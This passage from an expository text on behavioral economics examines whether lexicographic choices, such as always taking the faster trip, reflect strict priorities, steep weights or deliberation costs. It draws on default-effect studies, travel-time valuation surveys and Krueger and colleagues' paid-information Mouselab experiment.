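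Goldin and Reck assume that making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it, and that anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that choice. The 49.1% who signed up when they had to act would therefore also have stayed enrolled by default, and the 14.1% who opted out when enrolled by default would not have signed up. Together, these consistent choosers make up 63.2% of employees, and 49.1/63.2, or 77.7%, of them prefer to be in the plan.

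The other 36.8% follow the default, so their choices do not reveal their preferences. The share of all employees who prefer the plan could therefore be anywhere from 49.1%, if no default followers want to participate, to 85.9%, if all of them do. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck need to know how preferences relate to sensitivity to the default. One approach is to assume that default followers prefer the plan as often as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race. On this assumption, 70.9% of default followers and 75.0% of all employees prefer the plan.

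Another approach assumes that employees depart from the default only if the gain exceeds the cognitive cost of making an active choice. People with little at stake are therefore the most likely to follow the default, and their preferences may be more evenly divided. If everyone in a demographic group has the same cost and their gains from enrolling follow a bell curve, the shares who sign up and opt out determine the average gain and the cost, each relative to the spread of the gains. Under this model, 56.1% of default followers and 69.2% of all employees prefer the plan.

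This model estimates preferences and deliberation costs together, as an analyst of lexicographic choice would like to do. The same choices yield 56.1% or 70.9% for the default followers, depending on why we assume they follow the default. The bell curve is also an assumption.

Goldin and Reck also propose changing how strongly the frame affects people without changing what they want, for example by making them memorize a ten-digit number first. Economists can then estimate what share of the people who choose consistently only without the distraction prefer each option. In a made-up example about online privacy, 53% of the people who choose consistently even when distracted prefer to share their data, but only 25% of those who choose consistently only when not distracted do. A similar design could reveal what commuters want if they compare only travel times when distracted but consider other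 factors otherwise.

### Whether there is a true preference to recover

All of these methods except Ertemel's treat some choices as distorted expressions of what a person really prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification and include Kőszegi and Rabin among its practitioners. They argue that it models a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes the mistakes. Psychologists have no account of how the inner agent would reason, or why its reasoning would produce a complete and stable ranking of options.

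Their main argument uses a thought experiment about Joe, who chooses whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. These facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he would make no error in reasoning by choosing whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does. Choices might therefore still depend on the display after every error is removed.

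Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Paying a higher fare for an otherwise identical trip would be the same kind of mistake. But paying 46 cents to save six minutes trades money for time, and there may be no similarly objective way to rank those options.

In work from 2007 and 2009, Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to base welfare on choice itself. As Infante and colleagues describe it, their framework separates the objects of choice from conditions that a planner considers irrelevant, such as the position of food on a counter. If a person chooses the same way between two objects under all conditions, the planner respects that choice. If the choice varies, the planner may discard choices made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to attend to or process information. The framework leaves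 any remaining conflict unresolved.

Bernheim later defended a two-step version. The analyst first identifies the choices that merit deference, and then ranks one option above another only if, in those choices, the person never picks the second when the first is available. If someone values an object at $3 in one frame and $5 in another, and both valuations merit deference, the analyst concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Bernheim regards true preferences as a fiction, because people may weigh the aspects of an experience only when they have to choose, and may weigh them differently each time.

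This version needs a definition of a mistake that doesn't refer to true preferences. Under Bernheim's definition, a person makes a mistake if she misunderstands her options in a way that conflicts with information she has, and she chooses differently when she understands them. An American who steps into a London street after looking only to the left meets both conditions. Shoppers who buy less when price tags include sales tax may not meet them. Bernheim notes that shoppers in one well-known study knew the tax rates when asked, so the new tags may have changed what they cared about instead of correcting an error.

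Bernheim also refuses to call a choice distorted if no setting would remove the distortion. If a man wouldn't order salad under any conditions, an economist can't claim that he prefers it but doesn't order it out of habit. This rule excludes the earlier case of the habitual person with weights of 3 and 2, but only through a normative assumption.

Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Sugden's criticism if economists rethink its normative foundations. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) responds to Sugden and identifies limitations in his proposed alternative, which focuses on people's opportunities.

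### When a priority disappears

Suppose the commuter always takes the faster trip when comparing fares takes effort. An app then shows her each fare and the price of each minute saved, and she will now pay at most 30 cents to save six minutes. Should the app book the faster trip from the Norwegian survey, which saves six minutes for 46 cents?

Under Kőszegi and Rabin's approach, it should book the slower one if the display made deliberation easier without changing her tastes. In that case, her earlier priority came from the effort of deliberating, and the 30-cent limit reflects what she wanted all along.

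Bernheim and Rangel's framework gives the same answer if the planner decides that the old conditions impaired the traveler's attention to fares. Otherwise, the planner has to count both sets of choices. The traveler took the faster trip under the old conditions and would take the slower one under the new, so neither ranks above the other. The faster trip still ranks higher when it costs less than 30 cents extra, because she would take it under both sets of conditions.

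In Bernheim's two-step version, the answer depends on what she understood before the change. If she had seen the fares but misremembered them as equal, her earlier choices were mistakes and the app should ignore them. If she knew the fares but found them tiresome to weigh, she didn't misunderstand anything, and both sets of choices count. If she had never looked at the fares, she was arguably choosing between trips at unknown fares. Those choices would then not conflict with her later choices between trips at known fares, and the app could follow the later ones.

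Infante and colleagues' argument implies that when her priority disappears, this shows only that her choices depend on context. She may have had no exchange rate between time and money until the app prompted her to form one. If so, neither the old priority nor the 30-cent limit reflects an underlying preference. A planner who favors the choices she makes when deliberation is easy therefore needs a reason other than that they reveal her true preference. One possible reason is that she endorses those choices when she sees both sets side by side, but her endorsement might also depend on how the app presents the comparison.

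## Travel surveys in which a quarter of people never trade off

Most evidence on lexicographic choice comes from stated-choice surveys, which ask people to choose between hypothetical options described by a few attributes. In the Norwegian question about the 33-minute and 27-minute trips, for example, people decide whether to pay the equivalent of €4.60 per hour saved by taking the faster trip. Researchers vary the fares and times over many questions to estimate how much people would pay to save an hour of travel, and planners use the estimate to judge whether a new road or railway would justify its cost. The method relies on people switching from one trip to the other at some price, but many never switch.

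### How often people answer lexicographically

Killi and colleagues analyzed three internet surveys from 2002 and 2003. One covered people who drove to work in the morning rush hour, one public transport in Oslo, and one bus passengers and car drivers in the town of Tønsberg. Each person first described a recent or typical trip, and software then built pairs of trips around it. The questions came in blocks of six or nine, usually with three attributes. Price appeared in every block, but some of the other attributes changed between blocks.

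A person's answers to a block of questions counted as lexicographic if they always chose the trip that was best on the same attribute. People could answer "definitely" or "probably", and both counted as choosing that trip.

| Survey | Lexicographic answers in each block | Most common attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Car commuters | 24%, 24%, 21% | Travel time |
| Oslo public transport | 33%, 27%, 26% | Price |
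| Tønsberg bus passengers | 22%, 30%, 23% | Price, avoiding a transfer |
| Tønsberg car drivers | 41% | Parking fee |

These figures are for single blocks. Far fewer people kept to one attribute throughout, with 8.3% of the car commuters choosing the faster trip in all three blocks and 5.8% of the Oslo respondents choosing the cheaper one.

Some of the rarer patterns may be due to chance. If two trips always differ on an attribute, someone who picks at random has a 1 in 64 chance, or 1.6%, of choosing the trip that is better on that attribute six times in a row. That could account for the 1.4% of Oslo respondents who always chose the shortest walk in the first block, but not for the 24% who always chose the lowest price.

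When Killi and colleagues counted only "definitely" answers, the shares of people who never traded off fell by about half, to between 9% and 18% in Oslo and 23% among Tønsberg drivers. Among the car commuters, only a small fraction remained. Someone with a strict priority should have no doubt about which trip she prefers, so the many "probably" answers suggest that most of these people had no strict priority. Those answers are less informative about the other explanations, since a person may be unsure because the fares nearly changed her mind or because she barely looked at them.

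### What people said about their choices

Before making their choices, respondents rated how important the difference between each attribute's highest and lowest levels would be if two trips were otherwise equal. Among the car commuters, 77% of lexicographic answers came from people who had called the range of the attribute they followed "very important". The share was 42% among those who traded off. (The 77% counts answers, so someone who answered lexicographically in three blocks counts three times.) Killi and colleagues take this as a sign of steep weights, because it suggests people followed an attribute they cared about.

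But someone who simplifies also has to choose an attribute to follow, and she would sensibly choose the one that matters most to her, as in take-the-best. The rating question did not mention fares, so people who called a range of travel times very important may still have thought that a fare saving on offer could outweigh it. The ratings also helped the software choose later questions, so people who gave different ratings did not face the same trade-offs.

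The size of the gap also depends on which attributes are included. For Tønsberg drivers, the two shares were 77% and 23% across all attributes, but 77% and 60% for the parking fee alone.

After the third block, the surveys asked how many attributes had been decisive. Among car commuters, 36% of those who had answered lexicographically named only one, compared with 12% of those who had traded off. In Oslo the figures were closer, at 10% and 6.5%. Killi and colleagues reason that people who know they followed one attribute are more likely to have done so out of preference. But someone who deliberately ignores fares to save effort would also know it. The other 64% of lexicographic car commuters may be better evidence for steep weights, since they reported several decisive attributes though their choices always followed one.

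Between 55% and 86% of the people who named a single attribute as decisive explained that the others mattered little to them, and only a small fraction said that they were making the task easier. This counts against simplification if people know their own reasons and report them honestly. But of the 127 people across the three surveys who said that only one attribute had been decisive, 77 had not answered lexicographically. Some may have meant that one attribute usually decided, but their reports are still a poor guide to how they chose.

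### Fatigue and difficulty

Lexicographic answers did not become more common as the surveys went on, although they should have if people were simplifying because they were tired. Among car commuters, the share who always chose the faster trip fell from 21.7% to 19.2% and then 17.0%. In Oslo, the share who always chose the cheaper trip fell from 24.3% to about 14% in both later blocks.

Killi and colleagues note that a fall in lexicographic choice could be a sign of simplification, if people begin with an easy rule while they learn the task. The fall could also come from the change in attributes between blocks. In Oslo, the first block set price against walking time and the interval between departures, and the second set it against travel time and transfers. Some people who would not pay for a shorter walk may well have paid to avoid a transfer. About 10% of respondents did not finish the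 surveys, and they may have included the most tired.

A flat or falling trend is also compatible with a constant deliberation cost, because the test detects only simplification that changes over time, and it may miss even that if opposite changes cancel out. Sandorf and Campbell (2019), in *Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments*, studied a survey about chicken fillets in Ireland, looking for people who took the first option that was good enough. They tested 944 versions of this rule and found that only a minority of respondents kept to the same one throughout. They point out that tired people may accept worse options, while practiced people find it easier to weigh everything. Most choices in their data fitted ordinary utility maximization.

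Killi and colleagues also tested whether people who found it difficult to choose between the trips were more likely to answer lexicographically. Reported difficulty had no measurable effect among the car commuters, which seems to count against simplification. However, someone who looks only at travel time may find the choices easy because she has avoided the difficult part, and steep weights would also make the choices easy.

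The estimates are also imprecise. In the first block, the coefficient on difficulty was −0.18 with a *t* value of −0.34, which implies a standard error of about 0.53. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a 70% reduction in the odds of a lexicographic answer to more than a doubling, so an effect large enough to matter could easily have gone undetected.

### Income and distance as predictors

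Car commuters with higher household incomes were more likely to choose the faster trip every time, in all three blocks. On public transport, people with lower incomes were more likely to always choose the cheaper trip. Killi and colleagues argue that heavy weights on time or money explain both results, since richer people usually value time more relative to money.

In *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys*, Van de Kaa (2017) extends this argument with data on 7,147 Dutch travelers from 1988 and 1997. Each made twelve choices between two trips that differed only in time and cost. About 9% always chose the faster trip and 2% always chose the cheaper one.

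Van de Kaa reasons that people who truly disregard cost should be equally common at every income, after adjusting for differences in free time. But nearly all people who weigh cost should sometimes choose a slower trip to save money if their incomes are low enough. In the data, the share who always chose the faster trip rose with income, and the trend implied a share of zero at zero income. Van de Kaa concludes that almost nobody in the surveys followed a truly lexicographic rule, whether out of principle or to simplify the task.

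The conclusion depends on such rules being equally common among rich and poor. That is plausible for a fixed habit, but a deliberation cost gives richer people more reason to ignore fares. In the earlier example, two trips are six minutes apart, and the faster one is equally likely to cost €2.10 more, the same or €2.10 less. Looking up the fares is worth 30 cents on average to a commuter who values a minute at 20 cents, but only 10 cents to a richer commuter who values it at 30 cents. If each would pay 20 cents to avoid looking, only the richer one ignores the fares and always takes the faster trip. Steep weights don't explain her choice, because six minutes are worth €1.80 to her, which is less than the €2.10 extra she might pay.

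At a low enough income, every commuter in this example would deliberate. The deliberation-cost account therefore also predicts that the share of people who never trade off starts at zero and rises with income, so the Dutch data count much more against strict priorities and fixed habits than against this account.

Journey length distinguishes the two remaining accounts a little better. Killi and colleagues found that people with longer journeys were more likely to always choose the faster trip, although the effect was significant in only one of the three blocks for car commuters and in the Oslo block they tested. Because the software scaled most levels to the person's usual trip, a longer journey puts more minutes and more money at stake in each question, provided time and expense both grow in proportion to distance. Weighing time against money is then more worthwhile, so a fixed deliberation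 cost should make lexicographic choice rarer on long journeys. Steep weights can explain why it was more common if people on long journeys value each minute more, as other research has found.

This argument is weaker for public transport, where the fare for a trip twice as long may be much less than double. Each minute saved then costs less on longer journeys, so under either explanation people are more likely to always choose the faster trip.

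In the survey of car commuters, however, four lexicographic answers came from people who had called the range of travel times or fares they based their choices on "not important", and all four concerned very short journeys. If a commuter's usual drive takes eight minutes, the fastest trip on offer takes six and the slowest takes ten. With so little at stake, she may have taken the faster trip without thinking about the cost. Four answers are too few to show how common this is.

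### Narrower ranges

In the third block for car commuters, time and cost were set only 10% above or below those of the usual trip. A pilot study had shown that with wider ranges, people almost always put time and cost ahead of traffic information, the third attribute in that block. The Norwegian question about the 33-minute and 27-minute trips comes from this block.

Cutting both ranges in the same proportion leaves the exchange rate between time and money unchanged. For the commuter whose usual trip takes 30 minutes and costs €2, the least extra time on a slower trip falls from 7.5 minutes to 3, and the most she can save falls from €1 to 40 cents, so the threshold stays at €8 an hour. If she values an hour at more than €8, she has no reason to trade time for money in either block, but if she values it at less, she may have reason to do so in both.

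If comparing costs was worth 20 cents to her with the wider ranges, it is worth only 8 cents with the narrower ones. On this reasoning, a deliberation cost should have made lexicographic choice more common in the third block, while weighting time much more heavily than money should have made no difference.

The share who always chose the faster trip fell from 19.2% in the previous block to 17.0%. This is weak evidence against a deliberation cost, because chance could easily produce such a gap in samples of fewer than 300 people, and the narrow ranges came last, after some people had dropped out. Steep weights can also explain a real fall, because traffic information kept its full range, and someone who never gave up 7.5 minutes for better information might give up three.

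The narrower ranges had a clearer effect on the importance ratings. Among people who always chose the faster trip, the share who called the range of travel times "very important" fell from about 86% to 66%, so people noticed how much time was at stake. But a third of the lexicographic answers on time in this block came from people who did not consider the difference very important. They may have found the cost differences even less important, as steep weights would imply, or found the comparison too trivial to bother with.

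The choices in the Dutch surveys changed only in cost between 1988 and 1997. The amounts of money stayed the same while prices rose by about 25%, which made the cost differences a fifth smaller in real terms. Van de Kaa found that the share who always chose the faster trip reached 10% at a monthly household income of about 6,400 guilders in 1988 but about 4,800 guilders in 1997. People with a strict priority would not have responded to the smaller cost differences, but people with steep weights would have, as would people who saw less reason to look at costs. The comparison was not controlled, because the surveys questioned different people nine years apart.

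### Offering more compensation

A more direct test is to keep raising the compensation for people who refuse to trade. Cairns and van der Pol tried this with 203 university students in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour* (2004). The students chose between future states of health that differed in timing and duration, then answered a series of follow-up questions whose trade-offs depended on their previous answers. By the end, only one student had not traded timing against duration.

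Killi and colleagues cite this experiment and three others, including one by Rosenberger and colleagues from 2003, as evidence that larger compensation may lead more people to trade. *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation* provides similar evidence for environmental goods. It compared what people said they would pay to protect biodiversity with what they actually paid, and concluded that apparent strict priorities probably reflected high valuations.

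The students' answers are strong evidence against strict priorities in that setting, because a person with a strict priority would refuse every offer. They do not show why some students initially refused to trade, because a larger range can either outweigh a steep weight or make an ignored attribute worth considering, as in the model with options X and Y. Repeated questions about the same trade-off may also draw attention to an ignored attribute. Students may trade more readily over imaginary illnesses than commuters do over daily journeys.

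To separate the two causes, a follow-up would also have to remove the deliberation cost, as the free display does in that model. If the first offer a person accepted was the same with and without such help, the deliberation cost would not explain her earlier refusals.

Killi and colleagues conclude that steep weights and narrow ranges were the main cause of lexicographic answers in their surveys, though they do not rule out simplification. Kjartan Sælensminde, a Norwegian researcher who commented on their paper, argued in 2006 that lexicographic choices do not imply lexicographic preferences, and attributed such choices to both survey design and simplification. The evidence supports their shared doubt about strict priorities better than any particular division between the other two causes. Most of the tests check whether people's choices reflect what they care about, and a person who saves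 effort by following her most important attribute will usually pass.

### How the explanation changes the value of time

Whether researchers include people who never trade off time against cost can considerably change their estimates. Hess and colleagues show this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people chose between trips that differed only in time and cost. About 16% always chose the cheaper trip and 6% always chose the faster one. The same simple statistical model gave very different values of time depending on who was included.

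| People included | Number | Value of an hour in Danish kroner |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,197 | 37.92 |
| All except those who always chose the cheaper trip | 1,848 | 56.12 |
| All except those who always chose the faster trip | 2,072 | 28.32 |
| Only those who did neither | 1,723 | 44.20 |

If a road saved a million hours of travel a year, that time would be worth about 38 million kroner with everyone included and 44 million without the lexicographic respondents. The first figure is the better guide if those respondents have extreme but genuine preferences. The second may be better if they were using a shortcut, though it assumes that they value time much as everyone else does.

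People who trade off are not a reliable standard either. A respondent contradicts herself if she pays a high price per hour in one question and refuses a lower price in another. Among those who switched between faster and cheaper trips, 68% did this at least once, excluding a few who always picked the trip in the same position. When Hess and colleagues removed these people as well, only 545 remained, and the estimated value was 37.15 kroner. They regard its closeness to the original figure as a coincidence. Many of the contradictions may be slips, and a single slip would also make a person with a strict priority look like someone who trades off.

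A model can sometimes allow for a particular motive without excluding anyone. In an Australian survey about toll roads, 41% of commuters always chose the route with the lowest toll. With everyone included, the estimated value of saving an hour in free-flowing traffic was 9.57 Australian dollars. Leaving out the 41% raised it to 13.09 dollars. Hess and colleagues then kept everyone but added a fixed penalty for any toll, however small, to represent opposition to tolls as such. The value rose to 16.90 dollars, because refusals to pay a toll no longer all counted as evidence that commuters placed a low value on time. In another Australian survey, where only 12% of commuters always chose the lowest toll, adding such a penalty reduced the value from 17.39 to 15.31 dollars.

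The largest effect comes from a survey about landscapes. In *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006) asked people in Ireland to choose between programs that would improve rivers and lakes, wildlife habitats, hedgerows and pastures at a stated annual cost. Afterwards, 564 people reported which attributes they had considered. About a fifth named only one, and 31% said they had ignored the cost.

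A model that assumed everyone had considered every attribute estimated that the median person would pay €553 a year for the largest improvement to rivers and lakes. When Campbell and colleagues gave no weight to attributes that people said they had ignored, the median fell to €261. Estimates for the other improvements also fell by more than half, mainly because the estimated weight on cost roughly doubled once it excluded people who had ignored cost.

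Campbell and colleagues consider the lower figures more plausible, and the higher ones do seem excessive, since no program in the survey cost more than €80 a year. But the correction relies on people's own reports of what they ignored, and in the Norwegian surveys such reports often did not match the choices. Whether the correction is appropriate also depends on why people ignored the cost. Campbell and colleagues think people most likely ignored attributes that were irrelevant to them, though they do not rule out that some people were simplifying the choice. If some people ignored the cost to save effort, the weight on cost estimated from everyone else may be a reasonable guess at theirs. If they ignored it because they would gladly have paid any amount up to €80, the correction removes some of the strongest evidence that people value the landscape highly.

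## An experiment that charges people for information

Researchers could not tell from the Irish landscape survey whether people ignored the cost to save effort or because they would gladly have paid it, because researchers didn't know how much people valued each attribute or how much effort it took to consider it. In an experiment, researchers can set both by paying participants according to a formula that trades the attributes off against each other and charging them a fee for each piece of information they look at.

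Krueger and colleagues charged participants for information in an experiment with 2,368 people. The figures here come from their January 2022 preprint. The journal version is *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024).

### The task

The experiment uses Mouselab, a method from the 1980s. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) hid the details of gambles behind boxes on a computer screen and recorded which boxes people opened with a mouse, in what order and for how long. Opening a box was free in that study, but Krueger and colleagues charged a fee for it.

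In this version, a participant chooses one of six gambles. A bin holds 100 balls in four colors, and the screen shows how many there are of each. The computer will draw one ball, and its color determines what each gamble pays. The 24 payoffs (six gambles times four colors) start out hidden. The participant can click to reveal as many as she likes, and each one then stays visible. Depending on the condition, each click costs 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. She then picks a gamble and learns which color came up and what she earned after fees. Each participant played 20 rounds in about ten minutes and received 50 cents plus a points-based bonus that averaged $3.25.

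The attributes here are the four colors. Suppose the bin holds 70 red balls, 15 blue, 10 green and 5 yellow. A gamble's expected payoff, its average over many draws, is

0.70 × red payoff + 0.15 × blue payoff + 0.10 × green payoff + 0.05 × yellow payoff.

This is a compensatory utility, in which 14 extra points on yellow make up for one point less on red. Payne and colleagues point out that probabilities work as attribute weights when all the gambles share the same ones. Krueger and colleagues know the reward function because they wrote it. They only have to assume that participants want points and value each point equally, much as Kőszegi and Rabin assumed that people betting on a coin want more money.

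A participant who uses take-the-best opens the six red payoffs and picks the gamble with the highest one. She needs a second color only to break a tie, and ties almost never occur because there are about a thousand possible payoffs.

### Deciding what to look at

Krueger and colleagues model the choice of clicks as a Markov decision process. The states are the participant's beliefs about the gambles, and the actions are to open another payoff or to stop. Each click costs the fee and changes her beliefs. When she stops, she takes the gamble with the highest estimated value. The best policy maximizes the expected value of that gamble minus the total fees.

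The payoffs come from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 75 points when the stakes are low, or 150 when they are high. Every gamble therefore has an estimated value of zero before the first click. Opening a payoff adds that payoff times its probability to the gamble's estimated value.

With the bin of 70 red balls and low stakes, opening one red payoff and then choosing is worth about 21 points on average, compared with 1.5 for opening one yellow payoff. At a fee of 2 points, a red payoff is therefore worth opening first, but a yellow one is not.

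Suppose the first red payoff turns out to be 86, which gives that gamble an estimated value of about 60. Opening a second gamble's red payoff is now worth about 3.3 points, because it would change her choice only if it raised that gamble's estimated value above the first's. She should open it if the fee is 1 or 2, but at a fee of 4 or 8 she should stop and take the first gamble.

If she goes on to open all six red payoffs, she may find that the best two gambles have estimated values of 60 and 30. Opening the other six payoffs of those two gambles would be worth about 0.6 points but would cost 6, even at a fee of 1 point each. She should therefore stop, and she has then followed take-the-best exactly. If clicks are free, she loses nothing by opening every payoff and weighing them all.

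The result depends on the mix of colors in the bin. If the bin holds 25 balls of each color, the best two gambles might have estimated values of 24 and 12 after six clicks on one color. Seeing their other six payoffs is then worth about 13 points in total, so looking further is worthwhile at a fee of 1.

These calculations are manageable because they consider only a few clicks at a time. Calculating the best policy for every possible set of beliefs is not feasible, so Krueger and colleagues approximated it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. Their program estimates the value of a click by mixing three quantities. The first is the click's value if she chooses immediately afterwards, which is too low because it ignores later clicks. The second is the value of knowing everything about the gamble she clicks on, and the third is the value of knowing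 everything about all six gambles, which is too high. For each condition, the program tried 500 mixtures, simulated 10,000 rounds with each, and kept the one that earned the most. There may be a better policy that this search cannot reach.

Krueger and colleagues then grouped the policies' click patterns by similarity and found four strategies. Two were familiar. The other two, which they call SAT-TTB and SAT-TTB+, combine take-the-best (TTB) with satisficing (accepting the first option that is good enough).

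| Strategy | Payoffs opened |
|---|---|
| Full weighing | Nearly all 24 |
| SAT-TTB+ | Some or all for the most likely color, then some for less likely colors, usually for the most promising gambles |
| Take-the-best | All six for the most likely color |
| SAT-TTB | Those for the most likely color, one at a time, until one is high enough |

Take-the-best and the other strategies were not programmed in. They came out of a calculation that maximized only the points left after fees, so the lexicographic choices that take-the-best produces do not come from a strict priority.

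Without a fee, researchers have to guess how much weight people give to the effort of looking. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, ran an earlier version with 200 people and free clicks. They had to assume that each click took about 3 cents' worth of effort, and they chose that figure so that the calculated policy would click about as often as the participants did. On that assumption, the policy used take-the-best in every low-stakes round where one outcome was much more likely than the rest, but in only 20% of low-stakes rounds where the probabilities were similar. They acknowledge that fitting the figure to people's behavior is a limitation, since the same behavior cannot then show whether people look as much as they should.

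### How people responded

The experiment had two levels of stakes, five fees and five degrees of inequality among the probabilities, which makes 50 conditions. About 47 people took part in each.

The fee had the largest effect. When clicks were free, the calculated policy was usually to weigh everything. People also weighed everything almost only when clicks were free, though even then they were more likely to use SAT-TTB+. A one-point fee reduced the average number of clicks by about one standard deviation, and each later increase reduced it by a further quarter to a third of a standard deviation.

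As the fee rose from 1 to 8 points, both the policy and the participants used SAT-TTB+ and take-the-best less and SAT-TTB more. For participants, the logistic regression coefficients on the fee were −0.11 for SAT-TTB+, −0.051 for take-the-best and 0.26 for SAT-TTB. Participants also concentrated their clicks on fewer colors as the fee rose, and the biggest change was again between free clicks and a fee of 1 point.

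People used take-the-best more at a fee of 1 than when clicks were free, and less with each increase after that. In the model with options X and Y, lexicographic choice also rises and then falls as deliberation cost increases. Someone who expects it to keep rising could misread the fall as evidence against the costly-deliberation explanation.

The stakes had smaller effects, also in the predicted direction. When payoffs varied twice as much, people used SAT-TTB less and SAT-TTB+ more. When one color was much more likely than the others, they used take-the-best more. When the colors were about equally likely, the calculated policy most often used SAT-TTB+, but many participants picked a gamble without opening anything.

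Participants' strategies matched the policy's much more closely across whole groups than in single rounds. Within a round, agreement between the two was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People shifted in the right direction on average but did not reliably find the best strategy for each round.

### Which clicks point to cost

As in the model with X and Y, we cannot identify the cause of a person's choice from a record of what she looked at alone. A participant who opens only the six red payoffs may think further clicks are not worth the fee, or she may give her red payoff strict priority.

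Changing the fee can separate these explanations, but not every change in a participant's clicks helps to do so. The fee reduces her earnings whichever color comes up, so even someone who cares above all about what she earns on red has a reason to open fewer red payoffs as the fee rises. A shift from take-the-best to SAT-TTB therefore fits both explanations.

Clicks on the less likely colors are better evidence. A person with a strict priority on red has almost no reason to make them, even when they are free. A person who cares about expected points makes them when the fee is low and stops when it is high. In the experiment, strategies that include such clicks became rarer as the fee rose, which is hard to explain unless many participants valued the other colors and ignored them because of the fee.

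A person with steep enough weights would gain nothing from those clicks either, so charging a fee can reveal a deliberation cost but cannot distinguish a strict priority from steep weights.

Krueger and colleagues avoid that second problem because they chose the weights. If 97 of the 100 balls are red, the weights are steep whether or not a participant pays for clicks, and she loses little by ignoring the other colors. How often participants use take-the-best depends on both the steepness of the weights, which the probabilities set, and the fee for clicking, so lexicographic choice has more than one cause even in this experiment.

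The experiment supports inferences only about groups, because each participant faced a single fee. A person who used take-the-best at a fee of 4 might have looked at other colors if clicks had been free, or might have stopped at red out of habit whatever the fee. Some people used take-the-best even when clicks were free. To classify individuals, an experimenter would have to vary the fee for the same person and check that she was not just repeating her first routine.

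People may also respond to fees without weighing costs sensibly. Someone who resents paying for information may click less even when the information is worth more than the fee. Her response would still rule out a strict priority as the explanation, but an adviser who paid the fee for her would be correcting a mistake as well as saving her money.

The results of Lieder and colleagues suggest that habit plays some part. In rounds with one very likely outcome, participants used take-the-best 45% of the time when the top prize was 25 cents and 39% of the time when it was $9.99. With a fixed cost per click, the calculated policy stopped using it at the higher stakes. Overall, the policy opened 19.6 more payoffs when the stakes were high, while people opened 3.4 more. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may value each additional dollar less than the one before, which would make the higher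 stakes feel smaller. A habit of checking the most likely outcome would produce the same result.

### Too few clicks, or a hidden cost

Across all conditions in the larger experiment, participants made 3.8 fewer clicks per round than the calculated policy and earned 57% as many points. Krueger and colleagues asked how much of this shortfall could be explained by something the experiment didn't record, such as the effort of moving the mouse and taking in a number. When they added 2.1 points to the charge for every click, the policy made as many clicks as participants did. The added charge accounted for 23% of the gap in performance.

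Choosing the wrong strategy accounted for 63%. More than half of that came from rounds in which people gambled without opening anything when they should have looked. A sixth of the participants (394) gambled blindly in more than half of their rounds. Excluding them lowers the estimated hidden cost from 2.1 to 1.3 points.

Making information free would not remove deliberation costs, because the hidden cost would remain. A participant with a hidden cost of 2.1 points who faces a fee of 2 should act as if each click cost 4.1. In the earlier example, opening a second red payoff is worth 3.3 points, so she would take the gamble with an estimated value of 60 instead. She would open the payoff if the fee were her only cost. With no fee, she would still have a reason to leave some payoffs closed.

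But the estimate of 2.1 assumes that people respond optimally to their costs. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead gather less information than they should. The click counts are consistent both with people finding clicking tiresome and with people underestimating what they would learn. The preprint's abstract states that people tend to collect too little information, but the published abstract mentions only imperfect choices of strategy.

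The experiment has a small-scale version of the problem of separating reward from planner. The experimenters know what they pay for points, but not how much participants dislike clicking or want to finish. Someone who gambles blindly 20 times may be making a mistake, or may have decided that a few dollars are not worth ten minutes of attention.

### From clicks and points to fares and minutes

In the calculated policy, once a click opens a payoff, the program multiplies it by its probability and updates the estimate without error or effort. Participants did this fairly well, and 90% of the time they chose the best gamble given what they had opened. But they were given the probabilities, which determined how much each color should count. The commuter has to work out such numbers herself, and the fee for opening boxes doesn't measure that effort.

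Clicks may also change the thinking they are meant to record. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* mentions an argument that Mouselab encourages more deliberate thinking than less obtrusive methods such as eye tracking, although comparisons of the two have found little sign of systematic differences. A click shows that a payoff was on the screen, but not whether the participant used it. Lieder and colleagues add that judging how much people ought to deliberate would require a more detailed model of the mind, including working memory.

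The reward function that Krueger and colleagues wrote, which counts points, is also a simplification of what participants wanted. Payoffs could be negative, and a cautious participant may have cared more about avoiding a large loss than about her average earnings. She would then have had a reason to check unlikely colors that the calculated policy leaves unchecked.

The experiment also does not test the priorities people have in the rest of their lives. Few people care whether their points come from a red ball or a blue one, so strict priorities between colors were unlikely. Someone who trades off colors freely may still refuse to arrive late to collect her child, no matter how much she would save.

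An app could adapt the test to the commuter's own trips by hiding the fares and varying a small charge for revealing them. If she reveals fares for trips of different durations when it is free but stops when it costs 10 cents, fares probably matter to her and she ignores them because of the charge. The test would not reveal her exchange rate between minutes and euros, because nobody sets that rate for her on real trips. If she never reveals fares, she may give time strict priority, weight it so heavily that no likely fare would change her choice, or have a habit of ignoring fares that the charge does not affect.

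## What response times and time pressure can show

Most fares appear in plain view, so a commuter's clicks rarely show whether she considered them, but researchers can still record how long she took to choose. She should decide sooner if she stops at the first attribute that differs between the options than if she weighs every attribute. Psychologists have used response times to find out which method people use.

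### One process with different stopping points

*Evidence accumulation in decision making* (Lee and Cummins, 2004) treats take-the-best and full weighing as versions of one process. A person goes through the attributes one at a time and keeps a running total of the evidence for each option. She is using take-the-best if she stops as soon as any attribute favors one option, and full weighing if she continues through the last attribute.

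Suppose the commuter gives a trip 4 points if it is direct, 3 if it has a guaranteed seat and 2 if it has Wi-Fi. She compares a direct trip that has neither extra with an indirect trip that has both. After one attribute the direct trip leads by 4, after two it leads by 1, and after three it trails by 1. She takes the direct trip if she stops after the first attribute and the indirect one if she considers all three, although her tastes are the same.

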